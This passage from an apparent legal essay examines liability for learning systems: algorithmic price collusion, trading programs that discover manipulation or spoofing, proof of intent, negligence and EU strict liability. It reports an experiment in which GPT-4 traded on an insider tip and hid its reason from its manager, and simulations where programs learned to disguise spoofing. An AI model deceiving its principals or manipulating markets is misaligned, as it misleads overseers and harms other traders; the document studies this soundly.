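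The idea has some support in the case law. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court repeated an old formula, under which courts ask whether conduct stems from independent decision or from an agreement, "tacit or express". But the Court also confirmed that conscious parallelism is lawful, and a court would have to explain why using a program that learned to act in parallel counts as an agreement. Legislators could make the change openly by statute, and firms would know about it before they chose their software.

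Critics can also ask why a program should be forbidden to do what a person may lawfully do. The owner of a petrol station, for example, may watch the station across the road and match every price cut. Sethi answers that the law never approved of the higher prices that can result and only lacked a workable way to prevent them. That answer is good where a program's strategy can be tested, but it doesn't help much where a manager reads the program's advice and then sets the price. A strict rule for automatic pricing might also encourage firms to add a person whose only job is to approve the program's prices.

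Defining what the program must not do is harder. Suppose a legislature banned programs that respond to a rival's price cut with a cut of their own. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller whose rival drops its price to 1.60 earns the most in that round by charging about 1.53, so an ordinary competitor would also cut its price. Their collusive programs responded to a forced cut by charging roughly 1.54, and a court could hardly distinguish collusion from competition by that response alone. The better evidence of collusion is that both programs had been charging 1.78 beforehand, even though either could have earned more in a single round by cutting to about 1.60.

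A legislature could instead require every program to choose the price that earns the most against its rivals' current prices, ignoring later rounds. Firms could follow this rule and inspectors could check it. If both sellers in the simulated market followed it, prices would settle at the competitive benchmark of 1.47. But the rule would not prevent the harm that Brown and MacKay identified, because the fast seller's software in the earlier example followed it. The rule would also stop firms from looking ahead for good reasons, such as selling a new product cheaply to attract customers or holding back airline seats for people who book late.

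Sethi claims that prohibiting collusive algorithms "generates no error costs", meaning that it would not deter any useful behaviour. This is too strong, because it assumes that courts can separate the harmful part of a program from the useful part. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, points out that people cannot always interpret the rules a machine generates. In such cases, Sethi would run the program in a simulation, rather than rely on reading its code, and see whether it systematically arrives at reward and punishment. But Bichler and colleagues found that a language model's prices depended on how they connected it to the market, so the same program could pass the test in one simulation and fail it in another. Courts could reduce this problem by testing the program as the firm actually used it, against the programs its rivals used.

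Chen would regulate features of the software rather than treat collusion as the main question. These features include the data it uses, how firmly it commits a seller to a strategy, and whether competitors get it from the same company. A firm can comply with a limit on data more easily than with a ban on collusive strategies. Such limits could also cover a fast seller that raises prices without colluding. But they would burden many harmless programs, as New York's law does.

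The lack of field evidence weakens all of these proposals, though not equally. Sethi describes algorithmic collusion as "evidently ubiquitous", but his examples, which include housing, hotels and meat, mostly involve shared software or data, so they do not show that separate programs often learn to collude. In his favour, a court would apply his test to one program at a time, so a firm whose program passed would not be liable, however common collusion was elsewhere. Firms with harmless programs would still have to pay for testing.

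Harrington's proposal depends more on the experiments, because they would supply its list of forbidden properties. If researchers found a property that collusive programs needed and useful ones did not, banning it would do little harm even if collusion were rare. They have not yet found one that holds across Q-learning, newer learning methods and language models. A ban on punishing rivals, for example, would not cover the two UCB programs in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, which kept prices near the maximum without such punishment.

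## Intent when the strategy was learned

Many offences depend on what a person meant to do. Lawyers call the required guilty state of mind *scienter*. Market manipulation is a hard case for learning systems because the same order can be lawful or criminal depending on why a trader placed it.

Spoofing, which the US Congress made a crime in 2010, means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, gives the example of a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the price is $3.05. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00, and then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders think they see a glut of corn and lower their prices. Once the small order goes through, the trader cancels the large ones. But cancelling orders is normal, and Coscia, the defendant, pointed out that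 high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98 percent of theirs.

### Trading programs that found manipulation

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether a program could discover market manipulation when its builder did not intend it to. The simulated market had one stock and 900 ordinary traders, who forecast its price from its underlying value, past trends and a random factor. The program was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best solutions in each generation, recombines them and makes random changes. Each solution was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one or do nothing. Mizuta ran 1,500 generations of 10,000 solutions, or 15 million simulated markets, and selected solutions only for profit.

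The winning program bought heavily early, which pushed the price up. Traders who followed trends then kept the price rising with little further help, and the program sold at the higher prices. Mizuta also trained the program on fixed prices that did not respond to its trades, much like backtesting, the usual practice of trying out a strategy on historical data. That version bought the stock because it was cheap and never learned to manipulate the price, since it could not learn that its orders moved the price.

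The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how easily. Mizuta ran the whole process once. Every solution faced the same traders making the same random choices, so the program could learn exactly how they would respond. The traders were also easy to influence, because Mizuta set the maximum weight of past trends in their forecasts at 100 times that of the stock's underlying value.

A newer program needed only 500 practice rounds of 21 trades each. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, required it to finish each round with no shares, so it could not profit just by holding a stock that happened to rise. In their simulated market, a purchase of size v raised the price by

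θ × v^0.1,

where θ is a constant, and a sale lowered it by the same formula. A trade 20 times as large therefore moved the price only about 1.35 times as far. Someone could push the price up with 20 small purchases and then sell everything at once near the top. The program learned to do this. In 1,000 new simulations, it made a small but statistically significant profit when random price movements were low or moderate, though not when they were high. With moderate movements, it beat a conventional method that knew the correct equations but had to estimate the numbers in them from ten times as much data.

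Tsaknaki and colleagues built a market that could be manipulated, and they do not suggest that learning creates opportunities for manipulation where none exist. Their training reward gave the program immediate credit for every purchase. When they reversed the sign of that credit, the program sold first instead of buying first. It may have learned to collect the immediate credit without learning that its own trades moved the price.

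In other simulations, learning systems did develop spoofing itself. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes one in which a learning trader told only to maximise profit discovered spoofing, as long as it could place and cancel orders. In another, a model learned to disguise spoofing as market making, the legitimate business of offering both to buy and to sell.

Learning traders can also do harm without sending any false signal. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on simulated speculators with private information. The programs learned to react less to that information than competing traders would, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. Sometimes the threat of punishment sustained this restraint, but only if prices were not too efficient and the speculators' information advantage was not too large. In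 other cases the restraint came from learning biases the programs shared, and this kind of collusion survived even in efficient markets. A law against spoofing would cover neither kind of collusion, because the programs only traded less than they might have.

In an early experiment on insider trading by a language model, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users when Put Under Pressure*, 2023) had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and hid the reason from its manager. The result is mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is now several generations old, but it raises the possibility that a model's written reasoning could serve as evidence of intent. Riemer and colleagues' pricing experiments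 give reason for caution, because the models' reasoning did not reliably reveal collusion.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that AI trading could amplify shocks by leading firms to take increasingly similar positions. It also suggests that models might learn that they profit from market stress and "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events", a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in 2024 that some trading programs "could learn behaviour which actively amplifies shocks", according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. But a program that worsened a crash by selling heavily would not be spoofing, because it would intend to complete every sale.

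### How courts have found intent in software

In 2011, Coscia commissioned two programs to trade futures. They placed large orders to move the price towards a small order, cancelled the large ones, and then did the same in the opposite direction, all in about two-thirds of a second. In roughly ten weeks they earned him $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in 2017.

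Prosecutors had to prove that Coscia already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The design fitted that description, because the programs cancelled a large order after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as another trader accepted part of it, or once the small order had gone through.

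The trading record supported Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. Just 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders. Ripple wrote that no single piece of such evidence necessarily proves spoofing, but that the evidence as a whole allowed the jury to find intent.

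Coscia also argued that the law was too vague to distinguish him from traders who cancel lawfully. Ripple replied that the intent requirement makes that distinction, because a spoofer never wants the order filled. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is lawful even though it cancels itself if the market cannot fill it immediately, because the trader wants it filled.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, a civil case, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each when the exchange had few or no other orders. In April 2017, a fault at the exchange triggered automatic purchases for other customers at that price, far above the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken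 about the price, and that B2C2's programmer had set out to profit from such errors.

The court looked at what the programmer knew because both programs were deterministic: the same input always gave the same output. The trial judge had said that such programs "do and only do what they have been programmed to do" (quoted in University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2019). Two critics of the trial ruling, Low and Mik, objected that no programmer can know about a future mistake. The appeal judges answered that the programmer need not foresee the particular mistake. It would be enough to expect that kind of mistake and design the program to exploit it. They also counted anything the programmer or the person running the program learned before the trade, so someone who discovered the mistake and left the program running to take advantage of it could not rely on earlier ignorance. They found that B2C2's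 programmer had neither known nor had reason to know of the mistake.

### When nobody chose the strategy

Suppose a firm trains a program to trade futures for maximum profit and lets it place and cancel orders freely. After several months of live trading, its record looks like Coscia's. The program places large orders and almost always cancels them once a small order on the other side has gone through. Nobody at the firm asked it to use decoys or noticed the pattern.

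A prosecutor would have no witness like Park. Nobody wrote the conditions under which the program cancels orders, and the engineers would testify, truthfully, that they had asked for profit. The prosecutor would still have the trading record, but in Coscia's case that record supported an inference about a man who had specified how his programs should behave. The defence could call researchers to testify that a program can learn this behaviour by itself. Laboratory evidence would then help the defendant, as it does when firms deny that high prices came from an agreement.

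The approach in *Quoine*, which looks at what the programmer knew, does little better at first, because the programmer knew nothing about the strategy. SCL's *Explainable machine learning*, published by a British technology-law society, questions whether the programmer's knowledge is the right test for decisions made by machine learning. The court's rule about later knowledge is more useful, because it would apply as soon as somebody at the firm noticed the pattern and left the program running to profit from it. But this rule gives the firm a reason not to look for such patterns. The court would treat wilful blindness as knowledge only if the firm had deliberately ignored something obvious, and a pattern hidden among thousands of cancelled orders may not be obvious.

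Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, attributes the difficulty of proving intent to the opacity of the software. If someone writes a program to break into computers, a court can infer their intent. But a program designed to maximise profit may trade honestly or manipulate the market, and even its creators may be unable to tell which it will do. In a neural network, thousands of connected units contribute to each decision, and often no group of them corresponds to a reason a person would recognise. US manipulation claims can require proof that the accused acted with "the purpose or conscious object" of influencing prices. Bathaee concludes that opaque systems can make such tests impossible to satisfy, so the most harmful conduct could escape the most severe laws.

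Intent can be hard to prove even when the strategy is easy to read. Anyone could read the strategy that Mizuta's program found, because it was a list of instructions to buy, sell or wait. A prosecutor could use the list to prove what the program did and still find nobody who had intended it. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino, who concluded that the builder of such a program might not be liable under US rules. Better tools for reading neural networks would help investigators recognise manipulation and make it harder for a firm to say that it didn't know, but they would not show that anyone had wanted the program to manipulate prices.

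### Judging the effect instead

European Union law depends less on intent. Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, manipulation includes any trade or order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that holds a price at an artificial level. The regulation expressly covers cancelled orders and algorithmic strategies. A trader can avoid liability by showing a legitimate reason and compliance with a market practice that the regulator has accepted. Intent still matters for criminal penalties, because a separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

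A European regulator could therefore fine the futures firm if its large orders were likely to mislead other traders, even though nobody had planned to mislead them. The regulator would need evidence from a real market, so a simulation alone could not make the firm liable. But supervisors could use a simulation to learn which patterns to look for.

Without intent, it is harder to separate manipulation from ordinary cancellation. An honest trader's large order may also mislead others if the trader cancels it a moment later after a change of mind. The regulator would have to rely on figures like those used against Coscia, such as how long large orders stayed open and how rarely they were filled. Those figures were extreme in his case, but a program that learned a milder version of the strategy could be hard to distinguish from a lawful one.

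### Substitutes for intent

American courts could look for intent in the goal the firm gave its program. The futures program's goal was profit, which proves very little because every trading firm has the same goal. But if the engineers had rewarded the program for moving prices, or had removed a penalty for cancelled orders after seeing that the penalty reduced profits, a jury could reasonably infer that they wanted the manipulation that followed.

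Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. In the futures case, an expert could rerun a saved copy of the program and watch what it did whenever another trader was about to accept a large order. If it cancelled every time, it would behave just as a trader who intended to cancel would. The court would still have to decide who is responsible for that behaviour. A fine on the company that kept the profits seems fair, but imprisoning an engineer who knew nothing about it would be hard to justify.

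Recklessness is a lower standard than intent. A reckless person knows about a serious risk, or faces one so obvious that they must have known, and goes ahead anyway. Published experiments could matter most here, because they can help show what a firm knew. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that responsibility should depend on how each person acted, given what they knew about the system's tendencies. A warning proves more if it closely matches what the firm did. Mizuta's result is a clearer warning to a firm that trains its program in a simulator where orders move prices than to one that uses only historical data. The spoofing simulations match the futures program even more closely, since it could also place and cancel orders. The Bank of England's general concern about market stress would prove much less.

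Recklessness is not enough to establish spoofing under 2013 guidance from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The regulator could instead bring a civil case under its rule against manipulative and deceptive schemes, which covers reckless conduct, but it would have to convince a court that a few simulations made the danger obvious. A firm that had tested its program and seen it spoof would be in a much worse position than one that had never tested, so this approach could discourage testing unless the law also required it.

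Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two rules that would remove the need to prove a guilty mind. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where an offence requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a person's actual state of mind largely to protect human freedom, since people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may avoid saying or doing useful things, and that a program has no such freedom to protect.

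They apply the idea to defamation and copyright, but it would also work against the futures firm. Other traders would foreseeably misjudge demand after seeing the firm's large orders, so a court could presume that the program intended to mislead them. A court could also easily find it unreasonable that the firm did not limit cancellations or compare how often its large and small orders went through.

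But the people who run trading firms do have freedom to protect. If a court could later call their monitoring unreasonable, they might stop placing useful orders that they sometimes need to cancel. Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. For spoofing, a reasonableness test would increase the duty, because a human trader who cancels orders carelessly, with no plan to do so when placing them, has not spoofed. Presuming intent comes closer to treating human and AI agents equally, because a company can be liable when an employee spoofs on its behalf, and the program would take the employee's place.

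Bathaee would partly keep the existing intent tests where AI only helps a person decide. If the AI acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it. The futures firm would probably lose on this test too, since it set no limits on cancellation and did not notice the pattern for months. Bathaee rejects strict liability because a firm that cannot foresee what its program will do cannot take suitable precautions. That objection is weaker for spoofing now that researchers have seen programs learn it in simulations, and because a firm can check how often its large orders are executed even if it does not understand its neural network.

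## Negligence and strict liability

Experiments that often help the defence in price-fixing and spoofing cases can count against a firm in a negligence case. Negligence depends on whether the firm took reasonable care, and because of the experiments, the firm had warning of what its program might do.

The drivers would still struggle to use this against the petrol stations. Courts in the United States and England seldom make a careless party compensate strangers for purely financial losses, and an overcharge is purely financial. Physical damage makes a simpler example. Suppose a company sells a learning system that cools battery warehouses using as little electricity as possible. Researchers publish an experiment in which a similar system learned to let batteries overheat between temperature readings. No real warehouse has reported this. The company keeps selling the system, and a year later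 a warehouse burns down.

### What a careful company would have done

US courts often weigh precautions with a formula from a shipping case. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is careless to leave out a precaution if

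B < P × L.

The barge's owner had to bear part of the loss because, in a crowded wartime harbour, it should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

Suppose an independent temperature monitor would cost the cooling company $2 million and prevent the fire, which would cause $500 million of damage. Before the experiment, a careful engineer might have put the chance of a fire at 0.1 percent. The expected loss was $0.5 million, so the company could reasonably do without the monitor. If the experiment raises the estimate to 2 percent, the expected loss becomes $10 million, five times the cost of the monitor, and selling the same product without the monitor is now careless.

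The company's lawyers would dispute the 2 percent. That figure is the chance that the laboratory behaviour also occurs in real warehouses, multiplied by the chance of a fire if it does. If the chance of a fire is 10 percent, the chance that the behaviour carries over must be 20 percent. But the monitor is worth its price whenever P is above 0.4 percent, so the chance that the behaviour carries over only has to exceed 4 percent. A claimant could therefore admit that the experimental result probably does not hold outside the laboratory and still show that the company was careless.

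Causation is harder to prove, because the claimant must show that the cooling system more likely than not caused this particular fire, and a 4 percent chance falls far short of that. The warehouse's temperature records might supply the proof. If the court admits the experiment as evidence (see the next section), it would at most help investigators decide what to look for in those records.

The company might also answer that none of its competitors had installed such a monitor. Hand had rejected this kind of excuse in an earlier case. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when each lost a barge in a gale. The tugs' owner had not supplied radio receivers, and the crews' own sets were not working, so the captains missed a forecast that would have led prudent men to take shelter. Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*,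 Hand (1932) still held the tugs responsible, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Industry custom is still evidence of what is reasonable, and Hand noted that the tug companies had no settled custom about radios. Radios were also cheap and reliable, and the danger of storms to barges was well known. The monitor, by contrast, guards against something that nobody has seen happen in a warehouse. A court would probably find it easier to require one if several laboratories had reproduced the result, or if one competitor had started using monitors.

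*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies the tugboat case to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. When these companies publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the argument that reasonable care requires those standards. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's failure to do adversarial testing can be evidence of carelessness, especially where the industry regards such testing as best practice. It also points out that claimants can obtain a company's internal risk logs, so testing can create evidence against the company too.

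### The advantage of not knowing

If the cooling company repeats the experiment on its own product and the batteries overheat, a claimant will ask first for the company's report of that test. Without the test, the claimant has only a published result about someone else's system.

Chemical manufacturers have faced the same choice. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce, and partly blames the liability rules. People who fell ill had to produce scientific evidence that a product could cause their illness, but the manufacturer was usually best placed to do the research. Manufacturers that did none could generally avoid being sued, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance", while those that investigated might supply the evidence for a ruinous case against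 themselves, which Wagner calls a "penalty for knowledge".

Wagner's argument is about harms such as cancer, which may appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes. The cause of a warehouse fire is easier to trace. Learned collusion is more like cancer, because prices also rise for many reasons, drivers may not know that anyone has harmed them, and the supplier can rerun the program more easily than anyone else.

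*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a habit similar to the one in chemicals among cyber insurers and the companies they cover, which sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers when trying to limit their liability. Investigators' findings then stay secret, in case they become evidence of negligence, and other companies learn nothing from the incident.

Courts can weaken a company's incentive to stay ignorant by holding it to what it should have known. American product liability law has long covered dangers that a seller would have discovered with reasonable skill and foresight. Under this rule, the cooling company could not defend itself by saying that it had not read the experiment, and it might have to explain why it never ran the same test. But the rule only helps to prove carelessness. If nobody has studied the product, a claimant may still be unable to prove that it caused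 the harm.

Juries still sometimes punish companies for failing to test. In a Texas case about Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, the jury awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, although the evidence that the drug had caused the injury was weak. The judge later halved the punitive award. Wagner cites a survey of several jurors, which found that they had spent more time on the manufacturer's poor research than on any other evidence. Such verdicts make it riskier for a company to remain ignorant of its product's harms, but they are unpredictable and don't establish how much testing would be enough.

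Wagner proposes a clearer rule. A manufacturer that had not done a minimum of safety testing would face a presumption that its product caused the harm. The claimant would have to show only that the testing was missing, that people were exposed to the product in normal or foreseeable use, and that the product might have caused the kind of serious harm suffered. A manufacturer that had tested its product comprehensively and found it safe would be immune from suit. Manufacturers would have five to ten years to prepare.

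Applied to pricing programs, this would help the drivers with the weakest part of their case, proving causation. If a supplier had never tested whether its program learned to collude, a court would presume that the program had caused the rise in prices unless the supplier proved otherwise. The drivers would still need a law that let them recover the money.

The immunity is riskier than the presumption. Toxicologists had standard laboratory tests, but a pricing program's behaviour can depend on how its owner connects it to the market, as Bichler and colleagues found with language models. A supplier's program could pass every listed test and still collude once a customer installed it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against granting blanket immunity to companies certified against a standard. It favours making it easy for them to report incidents anonymously to a government database.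 A legislature could also require tests directly, as the section on required adversarial testing explains.

### Paying for harm regardless of care

Under strict liability, the cooling company would pay for a fire its system caused even if it had taken every sensible precaution. Its liability would no longer depend on what it knew, so a bad test result would hurt it less in court. The economist Steven Shavell concluded in 1992 that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to investigate their risks. Wagner objects that this assumes claimants can get evidence of causation from sources other than the firm. If they can't, a firm may still prefer not to know about its risks.

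The main economic argument for strict liability is about how much of a risky activity takes place. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compares the two rules by the incentives they give to reduce accident losses. Suppose the monitor only halves the chance of a fire, from 2 to 1 percent. It is still worth its $2 million cost, since it reduces the expected loss by $5 million, but another $5 million of expected loss remains. If the product is worth $4 million to the company and its customers together, after subtracting the cost of the monitor, selling it does more harm than good. Under a negligence rule, the company would sell it anyway, because a careful company does not pay for the fires that still happen. Under strict liability, it would have to count the remaining $5 million and would drop the product.

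A court deciding a negligence case can judge whether the company should have bought a monitoring tool, but it would struggle to judge whether the product was worth releasing. Strict liability leaves that decision to the company, which knows more about the product's benefits. Strict liability is also attractive when a harm is known only from experiments, because nobody yet knows which precautions work.

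Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, are more sceptical, at least about claims by customers. They find the case for liability weak for many products, because companies that sell unsafe products lose sales. Warehouse owners, for example, would probably avoid a cooling system with a reputation for fires. The argument is much weaker for pricing software, because a buyer such as a petrol station profits when the software overcharges drivers and so has no reason to return it.

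### When the company cannot pay

A company can lose only what it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a firm treats any liability beyond its assets as if it were equal to its assets. If the cooling company owns $50 million, a $500 million judgment costs it no more than a $50 million one. With a 2 percent chance of a fire, it expects to pay

0.02 × $50 million = $1 million.

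A $2 million monitor would then be a bad investment for the company, even if it prevented every fire and so avoided an expected loss of $10 million. Strict liability makes the company liable for the right amount but gives it no reason to buy the monitor.

This problem is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability completely. The table again uses the $2 million monitor that halves the chance of a fire. The monitor lowers the company's expected payment by 1 percent of its assets under strict liability and by 2 percent under negligence, where a company that installs it no longer owes anything.

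| Company's assets | Saving from the monitor under strict liability | Saving from the monitor under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| $150 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $250 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |

With assets of $150 million, the company would buy the monitor under negligence but not under strict liability. With $50 million, it would not buy the monitor under either rule. These figures are for a case in which courts judge care correctly and claimants can always prove their case. If the company expects some claimants to fail, it has even less reason to buy the monitor.

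One remedy is to require companies to buy liability insurance. Suppose the cooling company had to insure against the full $500 million. If its insurer could check whether it had a fully effective monitor, installing one would cut a fair premium from $10 million to almost nothing, so the company would buy the monitor. But if the insurer could not check, it would charge the same premium either way. The company would no longer be risking even its own $50 million, so compulsory insurance could make it less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, draws the same distinction between precautions that insurers can and cannot observe.

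Insurers can inspect a monitor more easily than they can tell how carefully a company trained its system. They would have no past claims from which to estimate the risk, because the harm has never occurred in use. An insurer that ignored the experiment and kept the old estimate of 0.1 percent would charge $0.5 million, and no discount on that premium would persuade a company to spend $2 million on a monitor. Compulsory insurance therefore works only if insurers use laboratory evidence to set premiums.

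Legislators could instead allow only companies with large assets to sell such systems. Shavell points out that this would keep out smaller firms that could afford the expected loss but not the loss if the harm occurred. In his example, a chemical plant has expected losses of about $100,000 but could cause several million dollars of damage.

### Charging for the disaster in advance

For the largest risks, Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could pay compensation. Courts would therefore be able to award punitive damages in smaller cases, so that companies pay for the risk of catastrophe before one occurs. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for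 companies to expect to pay roughly as much in damages as the harm they expect to cause.

The same idea would work for the cooling company. It has a 2 percent chance of causing a $500 million fire, which is $450 million more than it can pay, so $9 million of expected loss is uncovered. Suppose its system also has a 20 percent chance of causing a minor fire with $1 million of damage, and that the two fires never happen together. A court could add $45 million in punitive damages to the compensation for a minor fire, since 20 percent of $45 million is $9 million. The company's expected payments would then be $10.2 million, equal to the expected harm.

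The weakness is that if the company prevented only the minor fires, its expected payments would fall to $1 million while the chance of a major fire stayed the same. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could encourage companies to eliminate such warning shots without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He replies that courts should give great weight to how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a small accident leads to a large award only if preventing it would also tend to prevent the catastrophe.

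Courts would need good estimates of risks that have never materialised, and experiments would be one of the few sources. Courts would also have to depart from existing law. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 45 times the compensation.

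At a Harvard College (2026) talk, Weil was due to combine punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) rejects this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. For harms known only from the laboratory, Van der Merwe and colleagues are more convincing, because Weil's punitive damages require a smaller accident to happen first, and none has. A court cannot make a company pay for an experiment, though the prospect of an award may still influence a company that expects such accidents.

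### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability to software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A 1985 directive still covers older products. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

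The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the cooling company still controlled the software, it could not defend itself by saying that its system had learned the strategy after delivery.

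Claimants also get help with proof. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. A published experiment on a similar system could help to show that a defect is likely, but it would be weaker evidence that the defect caused a particular fire.

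The manufacturer can still use the development-risk defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, from the product's release until the product left its control, would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew, so a company cannot strengthen this defence by avoiding published research. Because suppliers often keep control of software through updates, an experiment published after the sale can count against them.

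One published experiment might be enough to defeat the defence. In 1997, the European Court of Justice considered the same defence in the 1985 directive and held that knowledge of a risk counts against a producer only if it was accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, thought that even an isolated scientific opinion could make a risk foreseeable, but doubted that a European manufacturer should have to know of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. A paper on learning systems that anyone can download is much easier to find than such research.

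Knowing about a risk in general may be enough to defeat the defence. In 2001, an English court rejected it in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. The blood services had known that some donated blood carried the infection, although they had no way at the time to tell which bags did. By the same reasoning, once it was known that such systems let batteries overheat, the cooling company could not defend itself by saying that it was unable to predict whether its own system would. But doctors had seen hepatitis C in real patients. If the overheating had been seen only in simulation, a court might find that the company had reason to suspect a defect but did not know of one.

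A paper would be stronger evidence against the company the more closely its experiment resembled the product. A paper that described a test the company could have run on its own system would be especially damaging, because the development risk defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. An experiment on a simpler program in an artificial warehouse would prove less. Member states may remove the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive.

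None of this helps the drivers. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to natural persons, which consists of death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), loss of property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A purely financial loss, such as an overcharge for petrol, does not qualify by itself. Even in the fire, the warehouse owner could not claim for the building or the batteries, although an injured worker or a neighbour whose home burned down could claim for their own losses. Drivers in the EU would have to rely on competition law instead and prove an agreement or a concerted practice.

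### Other claims in Europe and the United States

A second European proposal might have covered some of the losses that this directive leaves out. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have applied to fault-based claims and let national law decide which kinds of damage counted. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Each member state's own law therefore still governs negligence claims.

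In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no appeal court reviewed that ruling. The parents of another teenager brought similar claims against OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. These cases may establish that makers of learning systems are liable for defective designs, but they concern harm that someone has already suffered.

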